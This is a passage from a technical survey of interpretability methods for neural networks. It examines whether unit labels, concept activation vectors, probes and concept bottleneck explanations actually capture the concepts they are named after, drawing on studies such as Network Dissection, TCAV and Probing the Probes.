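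*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* reports that changing the IoU cut-off of 0.04 changes how many units count as detectors but hardly affects which networks have more of them. The cut-off therefore seems adequate for comparing networks, but a unit's IoU is more informative about that unit than whether it passes the cut-off. The best bus and airplane detectors in two newer networks, for example, had IoUs above 0.25, far more than the minimum.

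The researchers also showed people fifteen image patches that strongly activated a unit and asked them to vote on whether a phrase described most of them. For AlexNet's last convolutional layer, 71% of votes supported the automatic labels and 91% supported labels that people had written. For the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. But the raters saw only highly activating patches, so their votes help estimate P(concept | active), not how many examples of the concept the unit misses. The patches can also look more consistent than the unit is. For a "head" detector in a rotated layer, the top patches looked highly consistent, but the IoU over the whole dataset was lower than for the best single unit.

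### Butterflies and buses

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested whether units had the hit rates and false-alarm rates expected of any detector. They recorded the activations of AlexNet's units on the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly.

One unit in the first fully connected layer looked like a detector for Monarch butterflies, which appear in 59 of the 60 images that activate it most. That is well above the 75% that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues required of an object detector in 2014. But the dataset contains 1,241 Monarchs, so a threshold high enough to select only those 60 images excludes 95% of the Monarchs. The unit's activation was zero on 72 Monarch photographs.

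Lowering the threshold finds more Monarchs, but it also lets in other images. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold with the highest *informedness*, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. For this unit the best value was 0.82, which sounds good. If the hit rate were 90%, for example, the false-alarm rate would be 8%. With about 720,000 other photographs in the dataset, the unit would pick out roughly 1,120 Monarchs and 57,600 other things, so P(Monarch | active) would be about 2%. (Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above the threshold were not Monarchs, slightly more than is consistent with their other numbers.)

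They then took 49 units that Network Dissection had labelled "bus" in three networks and tested them on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which were from bus classes. The best unit had 58 buses in its top 100 images, and 22 of the 49 had five or fewer. For three of the units, the four example pictures on Network Dissection's website included a bus, although their top 100 ImageNet images contained none.

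This second test is somewhat harsh. ImageNet gives each photograph a single class, so responding to a bus in the background of a photograph labelled "traffic light" would count as an error. Network Dissection had also scored regions in a different collection of images. The units do respond to buses to some extent. One of the better ones had an average activation of 158 on buses and 15 on everything else, and 100 images chosen at random would usually contain no bus.

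Gale and colleagues grant that whether to call such a unit an object detector is partly a question of terminology. They suggest that a reasonable standard might be that, at some threshold, the unit has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. Both shares would then be above one half, so by the formula above the IoU would be above one third. No unit they examined came close to meeting this standard. But perfect selectivity is possible. In earlier work, Bowers, one of the team, found units in small recurrent networks that were more active for every word containing a certain letter than for any word without it.

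The low scores are evidence against the name "Monarch", but they don't show what the unit does respond to. Gale and colleagues think it responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes. If that feature were a pattern of orange and black, for instance, the unit could detect the pattern very well and still be poor at detecting the butterfly.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

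If "Monarch" might be too narrow a name, we need a score that favours the better name. Researchers have used many scores, often without justifying their choice. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng show that 19 existing evaluation methods fit one framework. Each method compares two lists of numbers: the unit's activations on a set of inputs, and the degree to which the concept is present in each input. The methods differ in the dataset they use, in the formula that compares the lists, in whether they score whole inputs or parts such as pixels, and in the source of the second list, which can be human raters, an existing labelled dataset, another model, or images generated to show the concept.

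Their motivating example is a unit that is active on pets and nothing else. The dataset has six images, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so the unit is active on the first three. Four candidate labels then score as follows:

| Label | P(concept given active) | P(active given concept) | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
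| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A rater who judges only the highly activating images sees a dog, a cat and another dog, which fit the label "animal" as well as "pet". Images of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo would separate the two labels, but the rater never sees them. More highly activating images would not help. Every pet is an animal, so P(animal | active) can never be lower than P(pet | active), and even "thing" would get a perfect score. P(active | concept) has the opposite fault of favoring labels that are too narrow, so "dog" and "cat" would each get a perfect score even though the unit responds to both.

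Oikarinen and colleagues turned these two faults into tests for any formula. The missing-labels test takes the correct list for a unit and deletes half of the positive labels at random, which imitates a concept that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until there are twice as many, which imitates a concept that is too broad. In both cases the score should fall. They required a drop of at least 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units. They ran the tests on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly and on real units in eight settings, covering both image and language models. These are some of the results for real units:

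| Formula | Units whose score fell with labels missing | Units whose score fell with extra labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(concept given active) | 98.7% | 0% | No |
| P(active given concept) | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| Balanced accuracy (hit rate and correct rejections) | 64.2% | 99.5% | No |
| Correlation, half top inputs and half random | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
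| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |

Only the last five of the 18 formulas passed. (F1 is the harmonic mean of the two shares. It always ranks labels in the same order as IoU, so in practice there are four different rankings.)

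Most of the failures occur because concepts are rare. Doubling the labels halves a perfect unit's IoU however rare the concept is, but it lowers accuracy only by the share of inputs that show the concept, which is 0.0001 for a concept in one image out of 10,000. The balanced accuracy of 85.6% that Bau and colleagues reported for their airplane unit has a similar weakness. Airplanes are so rare in ImageNet that deleting half the labels would lower a perfect unit's balanced accuracy by only about 0.0005.

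Random deletions and additions might be a poor model of how real labels go wrong, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests with a real subclass or superclass of each concept, taken from a dictionary of word relations. The same five formulas passed. The researchers also checked whether the formulas scored correct labels higher than incorrect ones on units whose correct label is known, mostly output units. A perfect formula would get 1 on this task. Correlation did best with 0.88, IoU got 0.81 and P(concept | active) got 0.67. P(active | concept) got 0.80, almost as much as IoU, so a formula can fail one of the tests and still often pick out the right label. Cosine similarity passed both tests, but its score on this task fell below 0.05 when the researchers added 1 to every activation in a model of bird species, which changes nothing of importance.

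As Oikarinen and colleagues say, passing the tests is a minimum requirement. Even a good formula cannot make up for a narrow dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues' BERT neurons, for example, had different themes in different collections of text. The main practical obstacle to using the formulas that pass is the number of human judgements they require. P(concept | active) requires judgements only for the images that activate a unit, but the formulas that pass also require them for the rest, most of which will not show the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no study with human raters that had used one of these formulas.

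### Testing a label on new images

Generating images that show a concept can take less work than searching for them. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* to check labels that come from top images. They take a unit's 20 most activating images, crop them to the region that activates it, cluster the crops, and use a model that matches images with text to propose two labels for each cluster. An image generator then draws pictures from each label. The label's score is the share of these pictures that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of ordinary photographs do.

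For one unit in a ResNet-18, the top images made both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat" seem like reasonable labels. When the labels were tested with new pictures, the first scored 0.26 and the second 0.98.

Ji and colleagues' labels scored 86% on average across the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, compared with 58% for labels from CLIP-Dissect and 45% for those from Network Dissection. They calculated their average after discarding the labels that scored below the initial mean. Without this verification step, their labels averaged 73%, so nearly half of the lead over CLIP-Dissect comes from dropping weak labels. The method is designed to drop them, but the 86% does not measure how often a label based on top images is right before that step.

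The score is a form of P(active | concept), so it cannot detect a label that is too narrow. If a unit is active on all dogs, the label "curly dense coat" would score near 1 as long as the generator drew curly-coated dogs. To catch the error, a researcher would also have to check what share of the ordinary photographs that activate the unit show a curly coat. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining the two measurements, using generated images for the first and human raters for the second.

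The method also depends on the generator being able to produce images of the concept. When Ji and colleagues applied it to a network trained on satellite images, which look quite different from the generated pictures, the average fell to 75%. The figure for CLIP-Dissect's labels also fell, to 43%.

### Units that respond to an absence

These checks all test for something that is present when the unit is active, but a unit can also depend on what is missing. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines a unit as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the unit's activation.

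The "dog" score in the three-pixel classifier, $S = 4h_1 - h_2$, is a simple case. It subtracts $h_2$, the brightness of the third pixel, so it is highest for the image (1, 1, 0). Someone looking at this image cannot tell whether the third pixel matters or just happens to be dark. The problem is worse with photographs, because many things are missing from any picture.

To find out whether this happens in practice, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most activated each unit in a network's final layer before the classifier. They pasted a patch of 48 × 48 pixels into a random corner and measured the activation again. Some patches were random, and others came from the image regions that activated the unit most or least. These are the average activations in three photograph classifiers:

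| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In VGG19, a random patch lowered the average activation by 10%, while a least activating patch lowered it by 68%. Both kinds of patch disturb the image in much the same way, so the disturbance alone cannot explain the difference. ViT-B/16, a transformer, showed a smaller effect in the same direction.

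An earlier method had found labels of the form "A and not B" by searching for the best overlap with labelled regions, but these labels did not predict this suppression. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in patches showing B, VGG19's average activation was 2.51, compared with 2.53 for random patches. A unit can be inactive wherever B appears only because B tends to appear in pictures without A.

Suppression is also easy to miss in recorded activations. Many networks set negative values to zero, so an image that strongly suppresses a unit looks the same as one that contains nothing relevant. To see suppression, Hesse and colleagues had to look at the values before they were set to zero.

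The researchers suggest that networks use the absence of features to separate similar classes. For example, one unit seems to respond to features of Border collies and to the absence of features of Leonbergers, another dog breed. The evidence for this pattern is a few units that the researchers inspected by eye. The patch experiment shows that something in the least activating patches suppresses a unit, but people chose the name "Leonberger" after looking at those patches, so it needs the same checks as a name for top images.

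Ignoring absences can have practical consequences. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier of skin lesions on images in which every benign lesion came with a colourful patch. A standard correction discouraged the network from using the patch as evidence for "benign", but the output unit named "malignant" still responded partly to the lack of a patch. When the researchers added patches to malignant lesions instead, the network recognised only 17% of them. Penalising the use of the patch's absence as well raised this to 43%.

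### Units with no single meaning

Some units are hard to name even from the images that activate them most. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows a neuron in DINOv3, a recent image model, whose four most activating photographs have no clear common theme. Images that three different methods generated for the same neuron also had little in common with one another.

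In a small pilot, Zhou and colleagues generated four highly activating images for each of 100 randomly chosen neurons. The language model GPT-5.4 then rated how clearly each set showed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. Of the neurons, 28% scored 3 or 4, compared with 74% of the directions that a sparse autoencoder had found in the same model. The pilot used one automated rater and no comparison sets of random images, so the gap between the two groups is more informative than either percentage.

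A common explanation is that such neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues treat a polysemantic unit as active for "A or B", so the label "A" is too narrow. For example, if a unit is active only on all 1,000 dogs and all 1,000 buses in a dataset, the label "dog" has a P(active | dog) of 1 but a P(dog | active) of 0.5. The label "dog or bus" would score 1 on both measures. But P(dog | active) would also be 0.5 if the other 1,000 images had nothing in common, so a researcher has to look at them to see whether they share a second concept.

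A unit can also seem to have one meaning at high activations and another at lower ones. One of the sparse autoencoder's directions appeared to detect tennis balls. As Zhou and colleagues generated images for lower activations, the ball faded and the images showed green surfaces with painted lines, like a tennis court. This is a single case, but anyone who saw only the images for the highest activations would naturally name the direction "tennis ball".

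### What partial units can do together

A unit that is a poor detector of a concept can still help the network detect it. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images each of dogs, buses and birds. Unit A has an activation of 1 on dogs and buses, unit B has an activation of 1 on dogs and birds, and both are 0 otherwise. As a dog detector, each has an IoU of only 0.5. But a unit in the next layer that computes $\max(0, A + B - 1)$ is active on all the dog images and no others.

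Units that each respond to only a few dogs can also cover most dogs together. The unit at the start of this section was active on 60 dogs and 40 other images. Sixteen such units with no images in common would together be active on 960 dogs and 640 other images, for an IoU of 0.59, compared with 0.058 for one unit.

Some evidence suggests that real layers carry information in this way. A random rotation removes most of the concept-matching units from a layer of AlexNet. But *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* reports that, after researchers retrained the layers above, the network classified scenes with 51.7% accuracy using the rotated layer and 51.9% using the original. The layers above therefore did not need a unit for each concept, and a network whose units all fail the earlier tests might still distinguish dogs from everything else.

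This defends the claim that the network has information about dogs, but it doesn't justify the label on the individual unit. In the first example, "dog" describes A and B equally poorly, and A's top images might all be buses. A claim about the group of units also needs to be tested on the group. With hundreds of units, a researcher can find some weighted combination that separates the available dog images from the rest, much as a classifier trained on labelled concepts does. That combination may work because of the grass behind the dogs.

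## Does a direction trained to detect a concept capture that concept?

To find a concept vector, researchers choose a concept first, rather than naming a unit after seeing its top images. They collect examples of the concept and look for the direction in a layer that best separates them from other images. This direction is a weighted combination of units, so it too may respond to the grass behind the dogs rather than to the dogs.

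### Testing with concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). To test whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
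3. Train a linear probe to tell the two sets apart. The concept vector $v$ is the direction at right angles to the probe's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.
4. For each zebra photograph $x$, compute how the zebra score $h$ changes when the layer's activations $f(x)$ move slightly along $v$:

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h(f(x) + \epsilon v) - h(f(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

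5. Count the share of zebra photographs for which $S(x)$ is positive. This share is the TCAV score.
6. Repeat with new sets of random photographs, typically 500 times, and test whether the average score differs from 0.5.

The last step is a comparison with a randomised baseline. Any set of images, even a random one, produces a vector, and moving along a random direction should raise the zebra score about as often as it lowers it.

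The three-pixel classifier from the first section shows how this can succeed or fail. Its "dog" score is $4h_1 - h_2$, so the gradient with respect to the layer is (4, −1) for every image. Suppose a dog's ears brighten the first two pixels and grass brightens the third. A simple way to get a concept vector for ears is to subtract the average representation of the random images from that of the images with ears. If the random images average (0.2, 0.1) and the images with ears average (0.7, 0.1), the vector is (0.5, 0) and $S = 4 \times 0.5 = 2$. $S$ is positive for every dog image, so the TCAV score is 1.

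Now suppose the images with ears were mostly taken on grass and average (0.35, 0.9). The vector becomes (0.15, 0.8), and $S = 0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2$. The TCAV score is 0, and the researcher concludes that ears count against "dog". New random photographs would give the same answer, so the significance test would not catch the mistake. The test only checks whether a direction has a stable effect on the class, so a direction wrongly labeled "ears" can pass.

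Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used photograph classifiers and found that "red" mattered for fire engines, "striped" for zebras and "female" for aprons, although none of these concepts was a class label. Thirty images from a search engine were enough to find that "arms" mattered for dumbbells. In one layer, "dotted" seemed important for zebras, but the significance test rejected those vectors.

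Kim and colleagues' best evidence for TCAV comes from an experiment with four networks trained to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in captioned photographs. They varied how often the captions were wrong, and each network could rely on the picture, the caption or both. Removing the captions and measuring how far accuracy fell gave them an approximate ground truth for what each network used. The TCAV scores for "image" and "caption" followed this measure closely, whereas people who saw saliency maps of such networks did little better than guessing at which one mattered more.

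The evidence that the vectors match their names is weaker, because it consists mostly of pictures. Kim and colleagues sorted images by their similarity to a vector and inspected the top and bottom three. When they sorted images of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, which suggests that the vector had picked up business suits. They note that such sorting can reveal biases in the example images.

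### A probe that never saw the concept

Most researchers judge a concept vector by how accurately its probe classifies images held back from training. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested whether high accuracy shows that the vector captures the concept. They used a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and took 148 kinds of object, such as "building", "dog" and "car", from the labelled images used in Network Dissection. They trained each probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without.

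They first trained an ordinary probe for "horse". They ran it on further images without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as showing one. Then they trained a second probe with these false positives in place of the horse images, so its training data contained no horses. They tested both probes on detecting horses in the same set of images.

Averaged over the 148 concepts, the ordinary probes were right 81% of the time and the false-positive probes 74%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the false-positive probes achieved more than three quarters of the ordinary probes' improvement over guessing without any examples of the concept. The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", objects often found in the same room, had a similarity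 of 0.44.

The accuracies are stronger evidence than the similarity. Both probes used the same 50 images as negatives, which makes their vectors more similar. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are unrelated random vectors of similar length in a space with many dimensions, $a - c$ and $b - c$ have a cosine similarity of about 0.5 because they share $c$. The researchers also used the first probe's output to select the false positives, so some resemblance was inevitable.

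The two probes may share more than background. Some false positives for "horse" may show cows, whose legs and hides look much like a horse's. But a direction for "large animal with four legs" is not a direction for "horse", and the ordinary probe's accuracy could not show which of the two it had found.

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows with two lines of algebra why even perfect accuracy would not help. Let $T$ be 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and let $N$ do the same for something that often accompanies it. Compare the scores

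$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + 0.5N$$

Both scores are at least 1 when the concept is present and at most 0.5 when it is absent, so each separates the two groups perfectly. But only $s_2$ changes when $N$ changes and the concept stays fixed.

Accuracy on the training images is even weaker evidence that a direction captures the concept, because the layer has far more activations than there are training images. All 148 ordinary probes classified every one of their training images correctly.

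### Which probes did better

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three other measures. *Hard accuracy* is the probe's accuracy on test images with random backgrounds substituted for the originals. The *segmentation score* is the share of the probe's positive evidence that lies inside the object's outline. *Augmentation robustness* measures how little the probe's output changes after mirroring the image, removing its colour, adding noise or swapping the background.

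They compared several ways of finding a vector. One trains the probe to match the object's outline instead of a label for the whole image. Another gives each filter a single weight, so that a feature counts equally wherever it appears in the picture. These are some of the results:

| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Difference of averages | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
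| Trained on outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Ordinary, one weight per filter | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Trained on outlines, one weight per filter | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |
| Average of the last two vectors | 84.8% | 58.6% | 20.5% |

On random backgrounds, the ordinary probe did little better than guessing. Some of that drop in performance may come from the network rather than the probe, since a horse pasted onto an unrelated scene is unlike anything in the training photographs. But the outline-trained probes were tested on the same images, and their performance dropped much less. Their lead on the segmentation score is less impressive, because the researchers trained them to match outlines.

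Using one weight per filter improved accuracy, hard accuracy and, in most cases, the segmentation score. It also makes sense because a probe with separate weights for each position can easily learn to rely on particular parts of the picture. Heat maps showed that many vectors for "building" depended on the upper corners, perhaps as a test for sky. The top-ranked images revealed such problems less well. Those for "car" showed streets with cars, which look right whether the vector responds to the cars or the streets.

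Augmentation robustness seems the least useful of the three measures. Every method scored above 0.9 out of 1, but a random direction would also score close to 1, because in a space with so many dimensions it is nearly perpendicular to any particular change in the activations.

No probe did well on all these tests, but the "dog" vectors did contain something specific to dogs. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed TCAV scores for these vectors on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Moving along the vector raised the network's score for a dog breed about 70% of the time, whichever method had produced the vector, while most other classes stayed near the 50% expected of an irrelevant concept. In several late layers, however, dog breeds did not stand out in this way. Probes tend to be more accurate in later layers, so this is a reason not to choose the layer by accuracy.

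### Different examples, different vector

If a vector partly reflects whatever accompanies the concept, a different collection of examples should give a different vector. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, by Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, tested this on one network, a ResNet18 trained to recognise scenes. They learned two vectors for each of 32 concepts, one from each of two labelled image collections, ADE20k and Pascal.

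A typical probe ranked a random image with the concept above a random image without it 92% of the time in ADE20k and 88% in Pascal. Yet the two vectors for the same concept, one from each dataset, had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and −0.02 for "rock".

The vectors could still have something in common. If each has a similarity of 0.28 to a shared "rock" direction and they are otherwise unrelated, their similarity to each other is 0.28², or about 0.08. The network may well have a common direction for a concept, but that direction would be a small part of what either probe found.

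The labels of single units also depended on the collection. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran Network Dissection on 123 units with each collection, and 60 of them received very different labels. One was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. They suspect the labels differ because the collections have different contents. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. They advise choosing examples that resemble the network's training images.

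They also question whether the concepts are simple enough to explain anything. One of their explanations for "bathroom" used five concepts, including "toilet" and "shower", and all five were harder for a linear probe to detect than "bathroom". If the network recognised toilets first and inferred the bathroom from them, we would expect "toilet" to be easier to detect.

#### Backgrounds

In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) studied how an object's background affects probes trained to detect the object. They trained probes for more than 50 kinds of object in seven networks, pasted the objects from the test images onto ten types of background, and measured how well each probe still marked the object's area. The score was the intersection over union of the marked area and the object's true area, relative to the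 average over all backgrounds.

Some changes were large. Probes for boats did 38% worse in front of machinery and 11% worse on roads, and probes for cats did 8% better indoors. Schwalbe and colleagues are most concerned about animals on roads, which a driving system must not miss, but the changes there were small. In the main comparison, probes for red foxes did 0.9% worse on roads, probes for elephants did 2.2% worse, and probes for sheep did slightly better.

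These differences are also hard to attribute entirely to a learned association, because objects are easier to pick out against a plain background. Boats did better on fields (18% above average) than at water (14%), and nearly every object did badly in front of machinery, which is full of edges and textures. Schwalbe and colleagues' other result is more direct evidence of bias. When they trained the probes on objects with random backgrounds, the vectors changed considerably, and the new probes did better on mixed backgrounds with little or no loss on the original images. One pasted version per training image was enough to produce this improvement.

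#### The same problem in text

Klein found the same effect in language models, where researchers can change only one attribute of a sentence. He trained many probes to detect whether a restaurant review is positive about the service, using reviews in which the opinions of the service and the food agreed 90% of the time. He then used pairs of reviews in which a person had rewritten only the opinion of the food.

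In Qwen2.5-7B, these edits moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service, depending on the probe, even though the probes were nearly equally accurate. When Klein trained the probes on reviews in which the two opinions were unrelated, the shift for the best probes fell to between 2% and 28%. Balancing the examples therefore removes much of the problem, but only for an attribute that somebody has thought of and labelled.

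Probes can also be selective. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports that its linear probes on two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, were almost perfectly accurate on their own concepts and no better than chance on all the others. Testing every probe on every concept is a much better check than a single accuracy score, though it still covers only the concepts tested.

#### Chance

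Even with the right concept and a good collection, the TCAV score depends on which random photographs are used as negatives. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that a researcher may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They prove that the variance of the vector falls in proportion to $1/N$ as the number $N$ of random examples grows. The variance of the TCAV score does not necessarily fall in the same way, because the score depends only on the sign of each $S$. In the three-pixel classifier, the vector (0.19, 0.8) gives $S = -0.04$ and a score of 0, while (0.21, 0.8) gives $S = 0.04$ and a score of 1. Kim and colleagues had recommended averaging over several runs, which reduces this variation.

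Brown and Kvinge found in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* that small changes to the positive concept images, even random noise, can also alter TCAV's results.

### Regions instead of directions

All these methods assume that a concept corresponds to one direction. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, argue that there is no reason to expect this, because nobody trained the network to separate the concept from everything else with a flat boundary. Suppose a layer places four animals at the corners of a square: tigers at (0, 0), zebras at (1, 1), lions at (0, 1) and cows at (1, 0). A straight line can cut off any one corner, so the network can recognise each animal. But the striped animals are at opposite corners, so no straight line can separate them from the plain ones. A linear probe for stripes would fail here, even though the layer places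 striped and plain animals at different points.

Their alternative is to find the region in which the concept's examples are dense. For a point $h$ in the layer, they compare its average closeness to the positive examples $p_i$ and to the negative examples $n_i$:

$$\rho(h) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \kappa(h, p_i) - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \kappa(h, n_i)$$

where $\kappa$ is large for points that are close together. In practice they fit a classifier with a curved boundary, which does a similar job with less computation. The TCAV score gives way to a simpler one, the share of a class's images that fall inside the concept's region.

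Crabbé and van der Schaar tested this on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and photographs of birds, with 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept. The curved boundaries were substantially more accurate than linear ones, especially in the later layers. They then correlated each method's scores with the share of each class that shows the concept according to human labels:

| Data | Regions | TCAV |
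|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

TCAV suggested, for example, that yellow wings mattered for classifying American crows, which don't have yellow wings. But the comparison favours regions by design, because a perfect concept detector would put the right share of each class inside its region whatever the network did with the concept afterwards. TCAV measures the concept's effect on the class score, and a network can represent a bird's wing colour without using it to classify the bird.

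A more flexible probe also makes it harder to tell what the network has learned. Schwalbe and colleagues point out that a sufficiently powerful probe would find any visible concept even in a network that merely copied its input, because the image itself contains enough information. They therefore use only linear probes.

Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer, using the records of 171,942 men. Their probes identified patients' cancer grades from the network with 90% to 100% accuracy, and they conclude that it had rediscovered the grading system. The network's inputs did not include the grade, but they included the two Gleason scores that doctors use to calculate it. The probes, which were linear in this case, may have done part of that calculation themselves. Repeating the test on the same network with random weights would show how much of the accuracy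 comes from training.

### The strongest tokens

Transformers divide their input into tokens, which are patches of an image or pieces of text, and each token has its own activation along a concept vector. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) compared tokens that people had labelled as showing a concept with tokens from inputs that did not contain it, and found that most had similar activations. Even in the best layers, only about 40% of the tokens showing a concept had a higher activation than 98% of the tokens from inputs without it. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the dog's tokens had fairly high activations along the "person" vector.

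The highest activations were much more reliable. Goldberg and colleagues built a detector that reports a concept if at least one token exceeds a high threshold. With Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, it reached an F1 score of 0.83 on a collection of everyday photographs. The next best method, asking the model whether the concept was present, reached 0.69, and averaging the activations over all tokens reached 0.67. For emotions in short texts, the detector still led by 0.45 to 0.35. It usually worked best when the threshold was high enough that only 5% to 10% of the tokens showing the concept exceeded it. Lower thresholds caused too many false alarms.

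Goldberg and colleagues trace this pattern to attention, the step in which each token collects information from the others. In a simplified model, an attention head that responds to the concept changes the activation $s_i$ of token $i$ to

$$s_i + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij} s_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\gamma s_i s_j}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma s_i s_k}}$$

where $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants. Tokens with high activations therefore collect mostly from other tokens with high activations. Take 20 background tokens at 0, one token at 1 and one at 2, and set both constants to 1. After one step, the values are about 0.14, 1.58 and 3.42. The gap between the background and the middle token has grown from 1 to 1.44, but the gap between the middle and top tokens has grown from 1 to 1.84. After many such steps the high activations even out again, but Goldberg and colleagues argue that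 real networks have too few layers to get that far.

These results are consistent with the earlier warnings about top-activating examples. The wheel unit in the second section also had a high P(wheel | active) at its highest activations, yet it missed nearly all the wheels. A detector that needs only one active token per image can still work if it misses most of the tokens showing the concept. If a car covers 20 tokens and each has a 10% chance of exceeding the threshold, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%, provided the tokens are independent. P(active | concept) can therefore be high for a whole image even when it is low for each token.

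A good detection score doesn't rule out the possibility that the direction is responding to something that often appears with the concept. If most photographs of cars also show roads, a strongly activated token on the road will also give the right answer. Goldberg and colleagues found some evidence against this by comparing heat maps of what resembles the strongest tokens in an image with maps of what resembles the general concept vector. On the everyday photographs and a collection of student essays, the maps based on the strongest tokens matched the human labels at least as well as the general vector's maps for all nine mapping methods. In one kitchen scene, the general vector's map for "person" spread over jars and pans, while the map based on the strongest tokens concentrated on the person.

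## Is the named concept in the image, and is the heat map in the right place?

Some classifiers use concept detectors to reach their answers, not only to explain them afterwards. For a photograph of a bird, they might list "black throat" and "striped wing" as the reasons for an answer, and researchers can draw a heat map for each concept. A user can then check whether the bird has a black throat and whether the map for "black throat" is bright over the throat.

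### Models that answer through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model gives an image a score for each concept on a fixed list, then computes the class from those scores. In the standard version, researchers train the concept scores on labelled images, which requires concept labels for the whole training set. The post-hoc version is cheaper. It takes a finished network, finds a concept vector $c_j$ for each concept from about 100 images with it and 100 without, and uses the vectors as a new layer. If $f(x)$ is the network's representation of image $x$, the value of concept $j$ and the score of class $k$ are

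$$u_j = c_j \cdot f(x), \qquad S_k = \sum_j \theta_{jk}\, u_j + b_k$$

where the weights $\theta_{jk}$ and the constants $b_k$ come from training on the classes. The class score is a weighted sum, so anyone can read off how much each concept contributed: $\theta_{jk} u_j$. But the step from the image to the concept values is as hard to inspect as any other network, and the vectors can respond to whatever accompanies a concept, as other probes do.

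### Is the concept in the image?

Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested the post-hoc version on CUB, a collection of about 11,800 photographs of 200 bird species with labels for 112 concepts. Their model named the right species 59.1% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the same network without the bottleneck. For each test image, they ranked the concepts by their contribution to the predicted class and measured the share of the top $l$ that the bird actually had:

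$$\text{existence}_l = \frac{1}{l} \sum_{r=1}^{l} \mathbf{1}[q_r \in \Lambda]$$

Here $q_r$ is the concept in place $r$, $\Lambda$ is the set of concepts that the labels mark as present, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. They also ranked the concepts by value alone and by weight alone:

| Concepts ranked by | Top concept present | Top three | Top five | Top concept present, species correct |
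|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution (weight × value) | 49.3% | 44.3% | 41.2% | 55.4% |
| Value | 84.3% | 80.1% | 77.2% | 85.4% |
| Weight | 39.2% | 37.9% | 37.1% | 48.5% |

The concept that contributed most to the answer was missing from about half of the birds. For one American redstart, which has a black throat, the top concept was "white throat". For a brown pelican, all five top concepts were wrong, including a bill shorter than the head.

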